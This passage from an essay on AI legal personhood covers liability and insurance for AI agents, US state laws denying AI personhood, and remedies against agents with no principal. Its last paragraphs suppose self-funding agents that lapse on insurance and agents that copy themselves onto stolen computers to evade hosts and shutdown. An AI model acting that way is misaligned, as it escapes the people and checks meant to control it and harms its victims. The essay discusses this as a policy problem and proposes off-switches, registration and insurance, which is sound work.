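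Supporters can reply that the agent's liability could be added to the developer's instead of replacing it, and that the law could require the agent to carry insurance for the full $100,000. Together these conditions would greatly weaken the objection, but also the case for personality, since a law could require the developer to buy the same insurance without making the agent a person. The third position therefore adds little when someone else can be held liable for the agent. It is more attractive when nobody can, because a fund of $10,000 is then better than nothing.

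Opponents add that fines can't deter something that doesn't fear losing money. Salib and Goldstein would answer that fear isn't necessary. A fine leaves an agent with less of the money it needs for its goals, so an agent that plans ahead will try to avoid another. That could work for an agent that has been trading for years to pay for its servers, but not for one that has no further goals once its task is done. In that case, any deterrence has to target people.

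### Laws against AI personality

American legislators have mostly sided with the opponents of AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. North Dakota is often listed with these states, but Liebman explains that its legislature removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". The original version would have denied personhood to corporations as well.

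Tennessee's governor signed a law excluding AI from personhood in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). The law, which the House had passed 93 to 2, excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March. An Ohio bill, still in committee in the spring, would deny AI legal personhood and also bar it from serving as a spouse, manager or property owner (Ohio Legislature, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*). James reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky, was introducing a bill that would deny AI personhood and also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*,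 2026).

The sponsors' motives vary. In Oklahoma, the aim was to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Washington's bill was a response to a local vote that gave a river legal rights, and it lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. An animal rights group is challenging Utah's law in court. The Regulatory Review criticises all these measures for settling the question with no expiry date or scientific review, and suggests that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. An expiry date makes sense for claims about consciousness, where the science may change. The rule that a company can't blame its software doesn't need one, because it would be just as sound if the software were conscious.

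These laws also have little effect on Bayern's method, because a company run by a program is still a company. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the status of such companies. By contrast, Delaware is exploring a new kind of entity, according to Hoel and Aguirre, similar to a single-member limited liability company but run entirely by an AI agent.

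### Dealing with an agent that answers to nobody

Suppose an agent with no known principal asks the Lisbon hotel for twenty rooms in May and offers to pay on arrival. The hotel should ask for payment now. If the agent acts for no person or company, there may be no other party to the contract and no one to sue if the rooms stay empty. If the agent acts through a company, the hotel has a contract with that company. The hotel can look up the company in a public register and send it court papers, but it can collect only what the company owns.

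An abandoned agent is often easier to deal with than it looks. Software is ordinarily property, so a bankrupt company's agent passes to whoever is winding up the company, and a dead person's agent passes to the heirs. The hotel can ask them, or the firm that hosts the agent, to switch it off.

Bystanders can't protect themselves by asking for payment in advance. If an agent with no principal hurts someone, the victim gets nothing unless they can find the developer, or whoever set the agent running, and prove a claim under ordinary liability law.

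Registration would only make that person easier to find, while compulsory insurance would pay for the damage. The insurer could also require a working off-switch. The European Parliament suggested both registration and insurance in a 2017 resolution, along with a fund for damage that no insurance covers. A self-funding agent might stop paying its premiums when business is bad, so its host should have to shut it down on the day its cover ends.

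Hosts and payment companies could refuse to serve agents without registration and insurance, which would stop most abandoned and self-funding ones. An agent that copies itself onto stolen computers needs neither a host's consent nor a bank account. Blycha and colleagues warn that unregistered agents able to replicate could contribute to broad economic instability. No insurer would cover such an agent, so a victim would have to rely on a public compensation fund, if one existed. Meanwhile, the police and security engineers would try to shut the agent down.
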